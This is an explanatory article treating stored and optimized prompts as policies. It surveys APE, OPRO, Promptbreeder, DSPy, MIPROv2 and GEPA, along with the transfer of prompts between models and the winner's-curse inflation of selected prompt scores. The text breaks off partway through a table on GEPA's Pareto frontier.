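# Optimized Prompts and Agent-Written Instructions as Stored Policies

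## How a stored text can act as a policy

A stored prompt is instruction text that is kept outside a language model and added to its input every time it runs. People write many such prompts by hand. Optimization programs such as OPRO and Promptbreeder produce others by generating candidate instructions, scoring each one on examples and keeping the best. Agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task over many steps, also write instructions for their own later use, in files such as AGENTS.md. Any of these texts can change what a system does without changing the model itself.

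A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. As *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) sets out, the network computes a score $w_i$, the logit, for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

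$$P(i) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

A program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The weights, written θ, are the numbers inside the network that determine the logits. Training sets them, and they do not change in ordinary use.

The prompt is all the input a model receives before it starts to generate. Most systems divide it into a system prompt, which the operator supplies and usually keeps the same from run to run, and a user message, which contains the specific case. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to test prompt optimizers on chess puzzles. The system prompt contains the instructions, and the user message gives the position, the side to move and a list of legal moves. The model has to return one move in a fixed format.

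### From text to action

"Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, defines a policy as "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take". If the rule involves chance, it gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, such a policy for chess assigns a probability to every legal move in every position.

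The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{situation})$, with the weights as the only adjustable part, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) follows it. But the same work also describes a language model as a function from a prompt to an answer, and for a deployed system the prompt needs its own place in the formula:

$$P_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{situation})$$

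*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) divides a language-model policy into a serializer, a model, and a parser. The serializer, which is ordinary code, turns the agent's history into a string, for example a system prompt followed by a transcript of past actions and observations. The model, with a given temperature and sampling rule, produces a distribution over continuations of that string. The parser extracts an action from the generated continuation, or returns a special "abstain" symbol if the output is malformed. The probability of an action is the probability that the model generates text that the parser maps to it.

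A stored prompt is part of the first of these components, so rewriting it changes the system's policy without changing the weights. A change in behavior can be attributed to the prompt only if everything else in the formula stays fixed. In the chess benchmark, an answer that the parser cannot read counts as wrong, so a new instruction can raise the score by fixing the format without improving the moves. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that two histories with identical implications for the hidden state of the world can still produce different action probabilities because the strings differ. The same presumably holds for two wordings of an instruction that a person would consider equivalent.

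Researchers can measure such a policy without looking inside the network. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the experimenters prompt an agent 100 times from one fixed state of a small cooperative game and count its actions. At that sample size, a probability near one half has a standard error of about five percentage points. They also compute the model's log-probability for each legal action and normalize across those actions, which avoids the sampling noise. *Group size effects* extracts the probabilities once for every possible memory state of an agent that has to choose a name, then runs its simulations from the resulting table without calling the model again.

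Anyone could apply that table as a policy by rolling dice, but the prompt that helped produce it contains no action probabilities until a model runs it. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammatical error correction, reports an instruction that helped one model and badly hurt another. The instruction, tuned on Google's Gemini, raised a Claude model's F0.5 score, which favors precision over recall, from 57.56 to 58.36. It lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 50.74 to 23.64. Batch size may account for some of the fall, because the study tested the Gemini prompt in batches of fifteen and Qwen's own tuned prompt in batches of five, the size at which Qwen does best.

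### One score, two ways to raise it

To improve a policy one needs a number to improve. Write $p$ for the prompt, $T$ for a distribution of tasks and $\mu$ for a scoring rule. Each task consists of an input $x$ and whatever the scorer needs to judge the output $y$, such as a correct answer or a set of unit tests, written $m$. The objective is the expected score:

$$J(p, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,m) \sim T,\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid p, x)} \left[ \mu(y, m) \right]$$

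This is a simplified form of the objective in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers systems with several prompts and several models and lists both prompts and weights as learnable parameters. $J$ can't be computed exactly, so in practice it is estimated as an average over test examples. In the chess benchmark, this average is the share of 559 held-out puzzles for which the model finds every move of the reference solution. With the one-sentence instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", GPT-4o Mini solves 5.84% of the puzzles and Gemini 3.5 Flash solves 55.40%. Because the same prompt scores almost ten times higher with one model than with the other, a score applies only to a particular combination of prompt and model.

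One way to raise $J$ is to train θ. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples several outputs for a problem, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make outputs with above-average scores more probable. The other way is to keep θ frozen and search over $p$. An optimizer proposes new wordings, runs the model with each on a set of examples, and keeps those that do well. Lesort and colleagues point out that because the optimizer doesn't need access to the weights, it can adapt a proprietary model whose weights customers cannot see. This can also be cheap, as their 141 optimization runs and the accompanying evaluations cost about $800.

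Prompt tuning and weight training can be combined. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) tunes the prompts first and then trains the weights with the prompts held fixed. *P^2O* (2026) alternates between the two, adding prompt templates only for the problems on which ordinary training gets little signal. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) changes both within a single training loop. Each iteration runs several system prompts in parallel on the same problems. The method uses the results to update the weights and rank the prompts, then creates a revised version of the best prompt. When DeepSeek-v3.1, a model with 671 billion weights, was trained on older competition mathematics problems and tested on harder ones, it scored 38.8% with weight training alone and 45.1% with both.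 The combination also beat prompt evolution alone.

Zhang and colleagues read this as a division of labor in which the prompt holds knowledge that can be put into words and the weights hold tacit skill. The scores are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. Because the weights change at every iteration, a stored prompt's $J$ can change even if its text does not, so scores from different iterations are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare prompts only within an iteration, using the same weights and problems, and carry the rankings forward with TrueSkill, a rating system like those used for tournament players.

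### Learned text, stored text and soft prompts

A prompt is learned when feedback from actual runs shaped its wording. This includes text an optimizer selected for its score and text an agent wrote after reviewing traces of its own work (a trace records one run's input, steps and result). An instruction that someone typed once and never tested is not learned. Someone who tries ten versions and keeps the best is slowly doing by hand what an optimizer does.

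The search starts from a seed prompt, which is often trivial. Agrawal and colleagues print one for a question-answering system that searches for documents twice. It instructs the model to write the second query from the question and a summary of what the first search found. Their optimizer, using GPT-4.1 Mini, produced a version about a page long. The new prompt directs the model toward documents the first search missed and warns against paraphrasing the original question. It also includes an example in which the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the region. These additions came from failed and successful runs, much as a change in the weights would have.

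*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls adaptation through the prompt "ephemeral and memoryless", because it leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged and disappears once the text leaves the input. Someone therefore has to store the text and load it again on every run. Otherwise, the system reverts to the bare model's behavior.

A policy can also be stored as a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that is tuned by gradient descent and goes into the network where the vectors for ordinary tokens would go. People cannot read a soft prompt. It is also tied to the model it was tuned with, because token vectors, or embeddings, differ between models in their values and often in their length. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that methods for moving soft prompts between models have to deal with these shifts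 between embeddings. Any language model accepts plain text as input, but only the score on the new model shows whether the intended behavior transferred.

### Transfer gain and regret

The source model is the one on which a prompt was tuned, or from whose runs it was written. The recipient is a different model, or a later version of the same one, that then runs the same text. A native prompt is one tuned directly on the model that runs it. Let $p_0$ be the seed prompt, $p_s$ the prompt from the source, $p_r$ the recipient's native prompt and $\theta_r$ the recipient's weights. Two differences describe what happened:

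$$\text{transfer gain} = J(p_s, \theta_r) - J(p_0, \theta_r)$$

$$\text{regret} = J(p_r, \theta_r) - J(p_s, \theta_r)$$

Both hold the recipient model fixed. This matters because a prompt moved to a stronger model will usually score higher than it did on its original model, and most of that rise may come from the stronger model's ability.

In an invented example, a recipient model scores 60% with the seed prompt, 66% with a prompt transferred from another model, and 70% with a prompt tuned on the recipient itself. The transfer gain is 6 points and the regret is 4, which add up to the 10-point gain from native tuning. The table shows this example beside two measured ones.

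| Case | Seed | Transferred | Native | Transfer gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 60 | 66 | 70 | +6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on chess puzzles (Lesort and colleagues) | 14.49 | 17.59 | 16.28 | +3.10 | −1.31 |
| Qwen3-8B on grammar correction (*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*) | 50.74 | 23.64 | 52.28 | −27.10 | 28.64 |

The regret in the second row is negative because it is measured against a native prompt found by a search with a limited budget, and another model's prompt can beat that one. In much of decision theory, regret compares a choice with the best possible one, so it cannot fall below zero. The winning prompt in this row came from Jev 1.13, a system that picks from the list of legal moves, generates no text, and scored only 7.27% with the seed prompt. The margin may be overstated, because Lesort and colleagues chose each source's prompt for its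 best single score on the test puzzles, while the native figure is an average over the prompts from three separate searches.

The transfer result in the invented case can be correctly described in three ways, depending on the comparison. The recipient gained 6 points over the seed without any tuning of its own, which Lesort and colleagues, who measure against the recipient's baseline, would count as a positive result. Oved and colleagues reserve "positive transfer" for a prompt that beats the native one, and this prompt falls short by 4 points, or 5.7% of the native score. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of prompts for varied creative writing, reports for one of its recipients the share of the native gain that remains after transfer, which here would be 60%.

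*APO-DD* (2026) concludes that improvements "do not necessarily transfer" after some prompts tuned on a Qwen model put a Gemma model below its seed score. Those prompts fail even the more lenient standard, which only requires beating the seed prompt. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) finds "partial transferability" because prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually beat the initial prompts on two other models, though by less than they did on DeepSeek-V3. A smaller gain on another model does not establish regret, which is the shortfall against a prompt tuned on that model. The other model may have had less to gain from any prompt, and only tuning a prompt on it would show whether that is the case.

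A regret near zero can mislead in the same way. None of the six optimizers in the chess study improved GPT-5.6 Luna's mean score over the seed, so a transferred prompt that had no effect on that model would show no regret. Interpreting a transfer claim takes all three scores, but experimenters often skip the native one because it requires a second search. In its Qwen3-32B test, *One Model, Many Modes* reports that the transferred prompts beat ordinary sampling on every diversity and novelty measure, but it omits the native score, so the regret is unknown.

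## Searching for prompts by score: OPRO and Promptbreeder

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), one of the simplest prompt optimizers. APE gives a proposer model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for an instruction that could have produced those outputs. By default, it collects 50 candidate instructions this way. It tests them all on a small part of the training data, drops the weaker ones, and tests only the remaining candidates on further examples.

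On 24 short language tasks, such as forming plurals, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Using the model's instruction without search or selection did worse on every task. Zhou and colleagues also tried an iterative version that asks for variations on the best candidates. The pool improved overall, but the top instruction tended to stay the same and the gains leveled off after about three rounds, so they left iteration out of the default method. In 2023 two groups at Google DeepMind published iterative methods, and both reported large gains from iteration.

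### OPRO: new prompts from a scored history

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO. Its main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.

1. The program assembles a meta-prompt, which is the text the proposer model reads. It contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, and three training problems with answers. It ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.
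2. The program sends the meta-prompt to the proposer eight times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the eight new instructions differ.
3. A second model, the scorer, tries each instruction on a fixed sample of 3.5% of the training set, about 260 problems. The share it solves is the instruction's score.
4. The new instructions and scores join the history, and the loop repeats. It stops when the proposer no longer finds anything better or when it reaches a limit, by default 200 steps.

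A full run can therefore test 1,600 instructions and run more than 400,000 questions through the scorer. The proposer receives each instruction's score but no explanation of its failures. Yang and colleagues tried including problems that earlier instructions had got wrong in the meta-prompt, and the results were about the same. Later optimizers that use traces make better use of errors.

In one run, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" scored 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% at step 6. The search found the best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", at step 107. It scored 80.2%, so nearly all of the gain had come in the first six steps.

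The standard hand-written prompt at the time was "Let's think step by step", which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Yang and colleagues compare it with OPRO's best instructions on the GSM8K test set. PaLM 2-L-IT is a version of PaLM 2-L that Google trained to follow instructions, and text-bison is another instruction-tuned model in the same family.

| Instruction | PaLM 2-L as scorer | text-bison as scorer |
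|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| APE's "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| OPRO, PaLM 2-L-IT as proposer | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| OPRO, the scorer's own model as proposer | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| OPRO, GPT-3.5 Turbo as proposer | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| OPRO, GPT-4 as proposer | 74.5 | 62.7 |

The well-known result is the 8.4-point gain over "Let's think step by step" in the PaLM 2-L column. In the text-bison column, the best gain is 4.1 points, one proposer's instruction only ties with the hand-written sentence, and GPT-4's falls below it. PaLM 2-L had no instruction tuning, and for that model the instruction served as the opening words of its answer. Without any such words it solved only a third of the problems, so it had more room to improve with a good opening than text-bison did.

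Small changes of wording changed the scores greatly. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. Yang and colleagues give this sensitivity as a reason for sampling several instructions at each step. It also means that an instruction's meaning alone isn't enough to predict its score, so some of the search is trial and error.

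One OPRO experiment tested whether the history helps by having the proposer write 50 instructions in a single step, with no record of earlier attempts beyond the starting instruction and its score. The best of the 50 on GSM8K was still "Let's solve the problem". The iterative search had needed fewer than 50 proposals to find "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test set. In other ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method), the search did better when the meta-prompt showed the scores and listed the best instructions last.

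### Promptbreeder: evolving the prompts and the requests for new ones

OPRO's request for a new instruction stays the same throughout the run. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) makes that request part of the search. It uses task prompts, which go to the model along with a question, and mutation prompts, which tell the model how to rewrite a task prompt. Each member of the population usually consists of two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model produces some working in response to the first task prompt, then uses the second to draw a final answer from it.

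The population has 50 members. To create each one, the program joins a plain description of the problem to a randomly chosen mutation prompt and a randomly chosen "thinking style", and the model continues the text. One thinking style is "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" The hand-written mutation prompts range from requests for detailed advice to "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"

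Selection works by tournament. The program picks two members at random and compares their fitness, which is accuracy on a random batch of 100 training questions. A mutated copy of the winner then overwrites the loser. If two prompts have true accuracies of 75% and 70% and are scored on separate batches, the worse one will win about one time in five. A run continues until training fitness levels off, generally after 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations.

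With $P$ for a task prompt, $M$ for a mutation prompt and $+$ for joining two texts, the basic mutation is

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P)$$

and the mutation prompt itself can change in the same way:

$$M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

Here $H$ is a fixed text, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Fernando and colleagues call this second operation hyper-mutation. The program immediately applies the new $M'$ to its task prompt, so a mutation prompt survives only if the task prompts it produces win tournaments. Another form of hyper-mutation ignores the old mutation prompt and writes a new one from the problem description and a thinking style. Neither $H$ nor the scoring rule ever changes, so the system can change only part of its own method for improving prompts.

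These are some of nine mutation operators, and the program picks one at random each time. Another gives the model a correct worked solution and has it infer the instruction, much as APE does. Others have the model continue a list of prompts from the current population or from past winners. Fernando and colleagues left the fitness values out of these lists because, in early trials, the model did not seem to interpret them correctly and copied existing entries. Yang and colleagues found that showing scores helped, even though both groups used PaLM 2-L.

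On GSM8K, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% with PaLM 2-L, compared with OPRO's published 80.2%. Its winning first prompt was the word "SOLUTION" with a stray quotation mark, and its second was empty. On AQuA-RAT, which contains multiple-choice algebra problems, Promptbreeder scored 62.2%, compared with 45.7% for APE's sentence. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line instruction.

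Promptbreeder's 3.7-point lead over OPRO is hard to interpret because the two groups ran their tests differently. Fernando and colleagues report that APE's "Let's work this out" sentence scores 77.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, while Yang and colleagues report 58.8% with nominally the same model. If differences in set-up can change one prompt's score by 19 points, they could easily account for Promptbreeder's lead.

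Fernando and colleagues tested the self-referential parts by removing them one at a time, in small runs with 10 members and 200 evaluations. Removing a part nearly always lowered fitness at the same point in the run. The largest loss came from starting with the bare problem description instead of varied rewrites of it. One part, drawing the initial mutation prompts at random from the list, made results on GSM8K worse. These tests measured training fitness during the run, which indicates how fast the search improves but not how well the final prompt works on new questions.

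In a further ablation on ETHOS, the full method reached 81.6% accuracy starting from the uninformative description "Solve the Problem". Accuracy fell to 64.6% without the operator that infers an instruction from a correct solution. It was 68.7% when hyper-mutation, the varied starting prompts and the varied mutation prompts were all removed. Restoring "online mutation", which seems to mean hyper-mutation, raised this to 70.4%, and restoring the random mutation prompts as well raised it to 73.7%. In these results, rewriting the mutation prompts during the run added less than two points, while variety at the start and worked examples added more.

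Fernando and colleagues also count how often each operator produced an offspring fitter than its parent on GSM8K. The rate was highest for hyper-mutation from a thinking style, at 42%, and was 23% for the version that uses $H$. For comparison, if a prompt has just beaten an equally good rival, an exact copy of it scored on fresh questions would exceed the winning score about one time in three, since any of the three scores is equally likely to be the highest. The most successful mutation prompt of that run, "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", is $H$ in British spelling, and the system's designers had written $H$ before the search began.

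### What later comparisons found

Yang and colleagues used large proposer models. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller models, using each one as both proposer and scorer. They ran 100 steps with eight proposals per step.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO | Instruction OPRO found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.26 | 29.81 | "The correlation is present" |
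| Mistral 7B | 37.52 | 32.13 | "Using the provided information, we can find the solution" |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.75 | 31.24 | "Let's think about" |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.35 | 27.98 | "The correlation is present" |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29 | 76.92 | A long sentence asking for "utmost precision" |

OPRO's prompts scored lower than the hand-written sentence on three of the four open models. The 1.5-point gap on LLaMa-2-13b is within sampling error for a test of 1,319 problems, but the 11-point gap on LLaMa-2-70b is not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimize their own prompts. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the request to the proposer. Four versions, all tried with LLaMa-2-13b, led to final accuracies between 10.39% and 31.24%, so someone still has to write a good prompt for the proposer.

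Because each model filled both roles, the main results don't show whether the proposer wrote poor instructions or the scorer responds badly to any short instruction. In another run, Zhang and colleagues kept LLaMa-2-13b as the proposer but used Gemini-Pro as the scorer, which raised accuracy by only about 5%. This suggests that the proposer was the bottleneck. Later experimenters usually avoid the problem by having a strong model write the prompts. For example, Lesort and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the prompts for all eight models in their main chess results.

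Another objection to OPRO is the time and money it takes. With Gemini-Pro, Zhang and colleagues spent 21 hours on OPRO and 4 hours on the hand-written sentence. Some of the expense is avoidable. In *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025), OPRO cost 18% more on average than a version of OPRO that started from APE's prompts, though the two performed about equally well.

By 2026 researchers were using these methods mainly as baselines. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026), for example, compares a newer system-prompt optimizer with APE-style sampling, OPRO and a version of Promptbreeder. The plain generate-and-select step still performs well. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) used APE's recipe as a control for more elaborate optimizers. The control gives a fixed proposer randomly chosen examples, scores the prompts it writes and keeps the best, without learning from earlier attempts. It came within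 half a percentage point of StablePrompt, which trains its proposer by reinforcement learning, at about a third of the cost. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it also matched the average accuracy of GEPA, an optimizer that revises prompts after reading traces, with 55% fewer runs of the system.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that 50 instructions written in one step did not improve on the starting one. Their instructions may have been less varied, since all 50 apparently came from one meta-prompt that included the starting instruction, whereas Chen's control draws new examples at random. The proposer models are also about three years apart. Chen's comparisons cover StablePrompt and GEPA, so they don't settle whether OPRO's history helps a current model. They do show that an optimizer's gain over the seed prompt is weak evidence for its particular mechanism, because generating and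 selecting prompts may account for most of the gain.

A prompt that does best on one benchmark may not help on another. OPRO's "Take a deep breath" beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 9 points on two other sets of math problems, with the same model. But *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that, across a wider range of tasks, revisions that raise the score on one benchmark frequently fail on another, and optimization methods that do well on logical reasoning can make mathematical reasoning worse.

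### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder all keep the candidate with the highest measured score, and that score is too high on average. Suppose an optimizer has 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each one on 50 questions. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. Treat the 20 errors as independent and roughly normal. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 82%. It is no better than the other 19, and on new questions it will again average 70%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 200 questions per prompt, the standard error halves and the winner appears to score about 76%.

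Real candidates differ in quality, so selection usually finds a better prompt than average. If the true accuracies in this example vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will score about 83%, but its true accuracy will be about 72%. The measured improvement over the average is more than five times the real one.

Independence is also a simplification, because optimizers often score all candidates on the same questions. An easy sample then raises every score, and this shared error cancels out when candidates are compared. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, selection inflates the winner's score by between 8 and 9 points instead of 12. The shared error still affects the reported score, and it can be large. In one comparison in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the raw inflation was 13.8 points with validation sets of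 16 items and 3.0 points with larger ones. Most of the inflation came from the luck of the sample, since the seed program's score on the small sets was off by between −8 and +17 points. The paper also includes ten runs of MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, on 16 items. In three of them, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the seed.

The example with 50 questions is close to how Yang and colleagues ran OPRO on Big-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 reasoning tasks. Each task has up to 250 examples, and they scored the candidates on 20% of them, at most 50. They report that training accuracies were often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracies. They argue that this does little harm as long as all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because their ranking stays the same. This is a fair defense of using training scores to choose a prompt, and most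 of their prompts did still beat human-written ones on the test examples, but it is no reason to trust the training score as an estimate of how well the prompt works.

Such an estimate has to come from questions that were not used to choose the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the person or program choosing among prompts has used the answers to the selection questions, even if the model has not. Fernando and colleagues took the fittest prompt of the whole run and then measured it on the test set. Yang and colleagues' GSM8K table instead shows, for each pair of models, the instruction with the highest test accuracy, so these instructions were selected partly by their test results.

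How much this matters depends on how many instructions were tried on the test set. At 80% accuracy on 1,319 problems, the standard error is 1.1 points, and picking the best of 20 equally good instructions would add about 2 points. The 8.4-point gain over "Let's think step by step" is too large to come from that selection alone. But 80.2% and 79.9% are indistinguishable on a test of this size, so these scores don't establish the order of the top entries.

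A clean test score describes only one prompt from one run, and another run of the same optimizer may produce a different prompt. Lesort and colleagues therefore marked a gain on the chess puzzles only where it passed a significance test across their three searches. In some cases, two of their optimizers returned the original prompt because they could not confirm that any new one was better. Returning the original in such cases is more informative than always selecting a new prompt.

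Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of the gain from optimizing prompts remains on new questions. They used GPT-5 to improve prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. The average gain was 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on the held-out tests, so about a third of the apparent improvement did not carry over.

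## Tuning whole programs and learning from errors: DSPy and GEPA

OPRO and Promptbreeder improve the prompts for a single question-answering step, but many systems chain several model calls. A system that answers questions from Wikipedia may write a search query, summarize the results, write a second query and then compose an answer, with a separate prompt for each call. Its training data usually contains only questions and final answers, not examples of good search queries. It is also hard to tell from a wrong answer which prompt caused the error. DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford, has optimizers for such programs, including GEPA.

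### Declaring a program and compiling it

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to write such a system as an ordinary Python program and leave its prompts to a compiler. The developer declares the inputs and outputs of each model call in a signature, which can be as short as `context, question -> answer`. DSPy expands the field names into an instruction. A module carries out a signature in a particular style. `Predict` requests the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` adds a field for reasoning before the output. Ordinary code connects the modules. The developer also writes a metric that scores the program's final output. It might check only that the answer matches the correct one, or also that the answer appears in a retrieved passage.

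The compiler takes the program, the metric and some training inputs, and returns the same program with better prompts. It can change each prompt's instruction and its demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with a suitable output. The 2023 compilers mainly changed the demonstrations.

The training data for a program that searches twice may contain questions and answers but no search queries. The compiler runs the program on a question and records each module's input and output. If the final answer passes the metric, the compiler saves each record as a demonstration for that module. Otherwise, it discards them. One successful run therefore provides examples of both queries and the final answer without anyone writing them by hand. Khattab and colleagues call this bootstrapping. It treats every step of a successful run as correct, but a model can guess the right answer after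 a useless search, and the useless query then becomes an example to imitate.

The compiler assembles several sets of demonstrations, tries the program with each set on validation questions, and keeps the best set. A compiled program can also generate demonstrations for a second round, which helps if the original program rarely succeeds.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved 25.2% of the test problems with a plain question-to-answer module, and 61.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping. Khattab and colleagues inspected the compiled prompts and found that the model was now reasoning inside the answer field. The metric checks only the last number in that field, so traces that included reasoning had passed and become demonstrations. With the `ChainOfThought` module, demonstrations from the model's own runs did about as well as reasoning written by people (72.9% against 72.4%). On HotpotQA, whose questions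 require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the two-search program gave exactly the right answer 39.6% of the time with bootstrapped demonstrations and 31.2% with randomly chosen training examples.

### MIPROv2: searching over combinations

These compilers left the instructions unchanged. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) added them to the search with an optimizer called MIPRO, which DSPy now includes as MIPROv2. MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. A proposer model then writes several candidate instructions for each module, using summaries of the dataset and the program's code along with some of the demonstrations. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations.

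The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of modules. In its "heavy" setting, MIPROv2 creates 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each module. A program with two modules then has 18⁴ = 104,976 possible combinations, and one with four modules has about 11 billion. In one experiment with a four-module program, MIPROv2 was limited to 6,926 runs, enough to test only 23 combinations on all 300 validation examples.

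MIPRO therefore tests each combination on a small random batch and uses the results to decide what to try next. It uses a form of Bayesian optimization called the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which divides past trials into a better and a worse group and estimates how common each choice is in both. The next trial favors instructions and demonstrations that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. Periodically, MIPRO runs the combination with the best average score so far on the full set of examples. At the end, it returns the best of the fully tested combinations.

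With Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by up to 13 percentage points. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good demonstrations were often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more in tasks with conditional rules. One weakness they identified is that MIPRO fixes its candidates before it starts searching over combinations. As a result, it can learn from a failed trial to avoid an instruction, but it can't use the failure to write a better one.

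### The compiled prompt as an output

DSPy can save a compiled program's prompts to a file and load them on another machine. The developer didn't write these prompts and normally has no reason to edit them. They are generated from the program, the examples and the metric, much as an executable file is compiled from source code. To get different behavior, the developer changes the metric or the examples and recompiles. Recompiling can also produce a prompt for a new model.

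DSPy's official tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* starts with the instruction "Write a classical haiku given the provided inputs." The metric counts lines and syllables, and lowers the score for using the first person, repeating the inputs, or including too many adjectives or articles. GEPA turned this instruction into a long list of rules requiring exact 5-7-5 syllable counts, no first-person pronouns, and few adjectives and articles. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, improved its score from 78.1% to 90.1%. The larger GPT-5.4 had scored 82.4% with the original instruction.

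Most of these rules were already in the metric's code, and the optimizer put them into the prompt. Pasting the metric's checklist into the prompt by hand might have produced much of the same gain, but the tutorial doesn't include that comparison. It also has no score on held-out examples, so some of the 12-point rise may come from selection.

The comparison with a software compiler is limited because a prompt optimizer only has to raise a score, while a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code.

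### GEPA: revising a prompt after reading the trace

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, writes new instructions throughout the search, based on errors in earlier runs. Agrawal and colleagues divide the available examples into a training set for finding errors to learn from and a validation set for comparing candidates. A candidate is a complete version of the program, with one prompt per module.

1. GEPA scores the seed program on every validation example.
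2. It samples a candidate to improve, choosing among those that have the best score on at least one validation example.
3. It picks one module, taking the modules in turn, and runs the candidate on three training examples. It records the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the metric.
4. A proposer model reads the module's current prompt together with these records and writes a replacement.
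5. GEPA runs the edited program on the same three examples and discards it unless the average score has improved.
6. If the edited program passes, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

In step 4, GEPA instructs the proposer to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and put it in the new prompt, along with any general strategy that worked. This is one reason GEPA's prompts often read like briefing notes for the task.

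The written feedback can be specific. For the HotpotQA program, it lists the documents the search has not yet found. For a program that delegates private requests to an outside model, it gives separate scores for response quality and leaks of personal information. GEPA also works with a metric that returns only a number, but according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the proposer then gets only a generic line stating the score. It then has to work out what went wrong from the trace alone.

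Three examples make a weak test. If the old and new prompts each solve half of all questions and their results are independent, the new prompt will do better on three questions 34% of the time by luck. Step 5 uses little compute to drop bad edits, and most of the selection happens on the validation set. If the developer doesn't supply a validation set, DSPy selects prompts on the training examples instead. The proposer has already read those examples, so a prompt can score highest by repeating facts from them.

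### Why GEPA keeps a prompt with a lower average

Agrawal and colleagues call the candidates eligible in step 2 the Pareto frontier. In this invented example, three prompts each receive scores from 0 to 100 on three tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | **80** | 30 | 66.7 |
| B | 20 | 30 | **90** | 46.7 |
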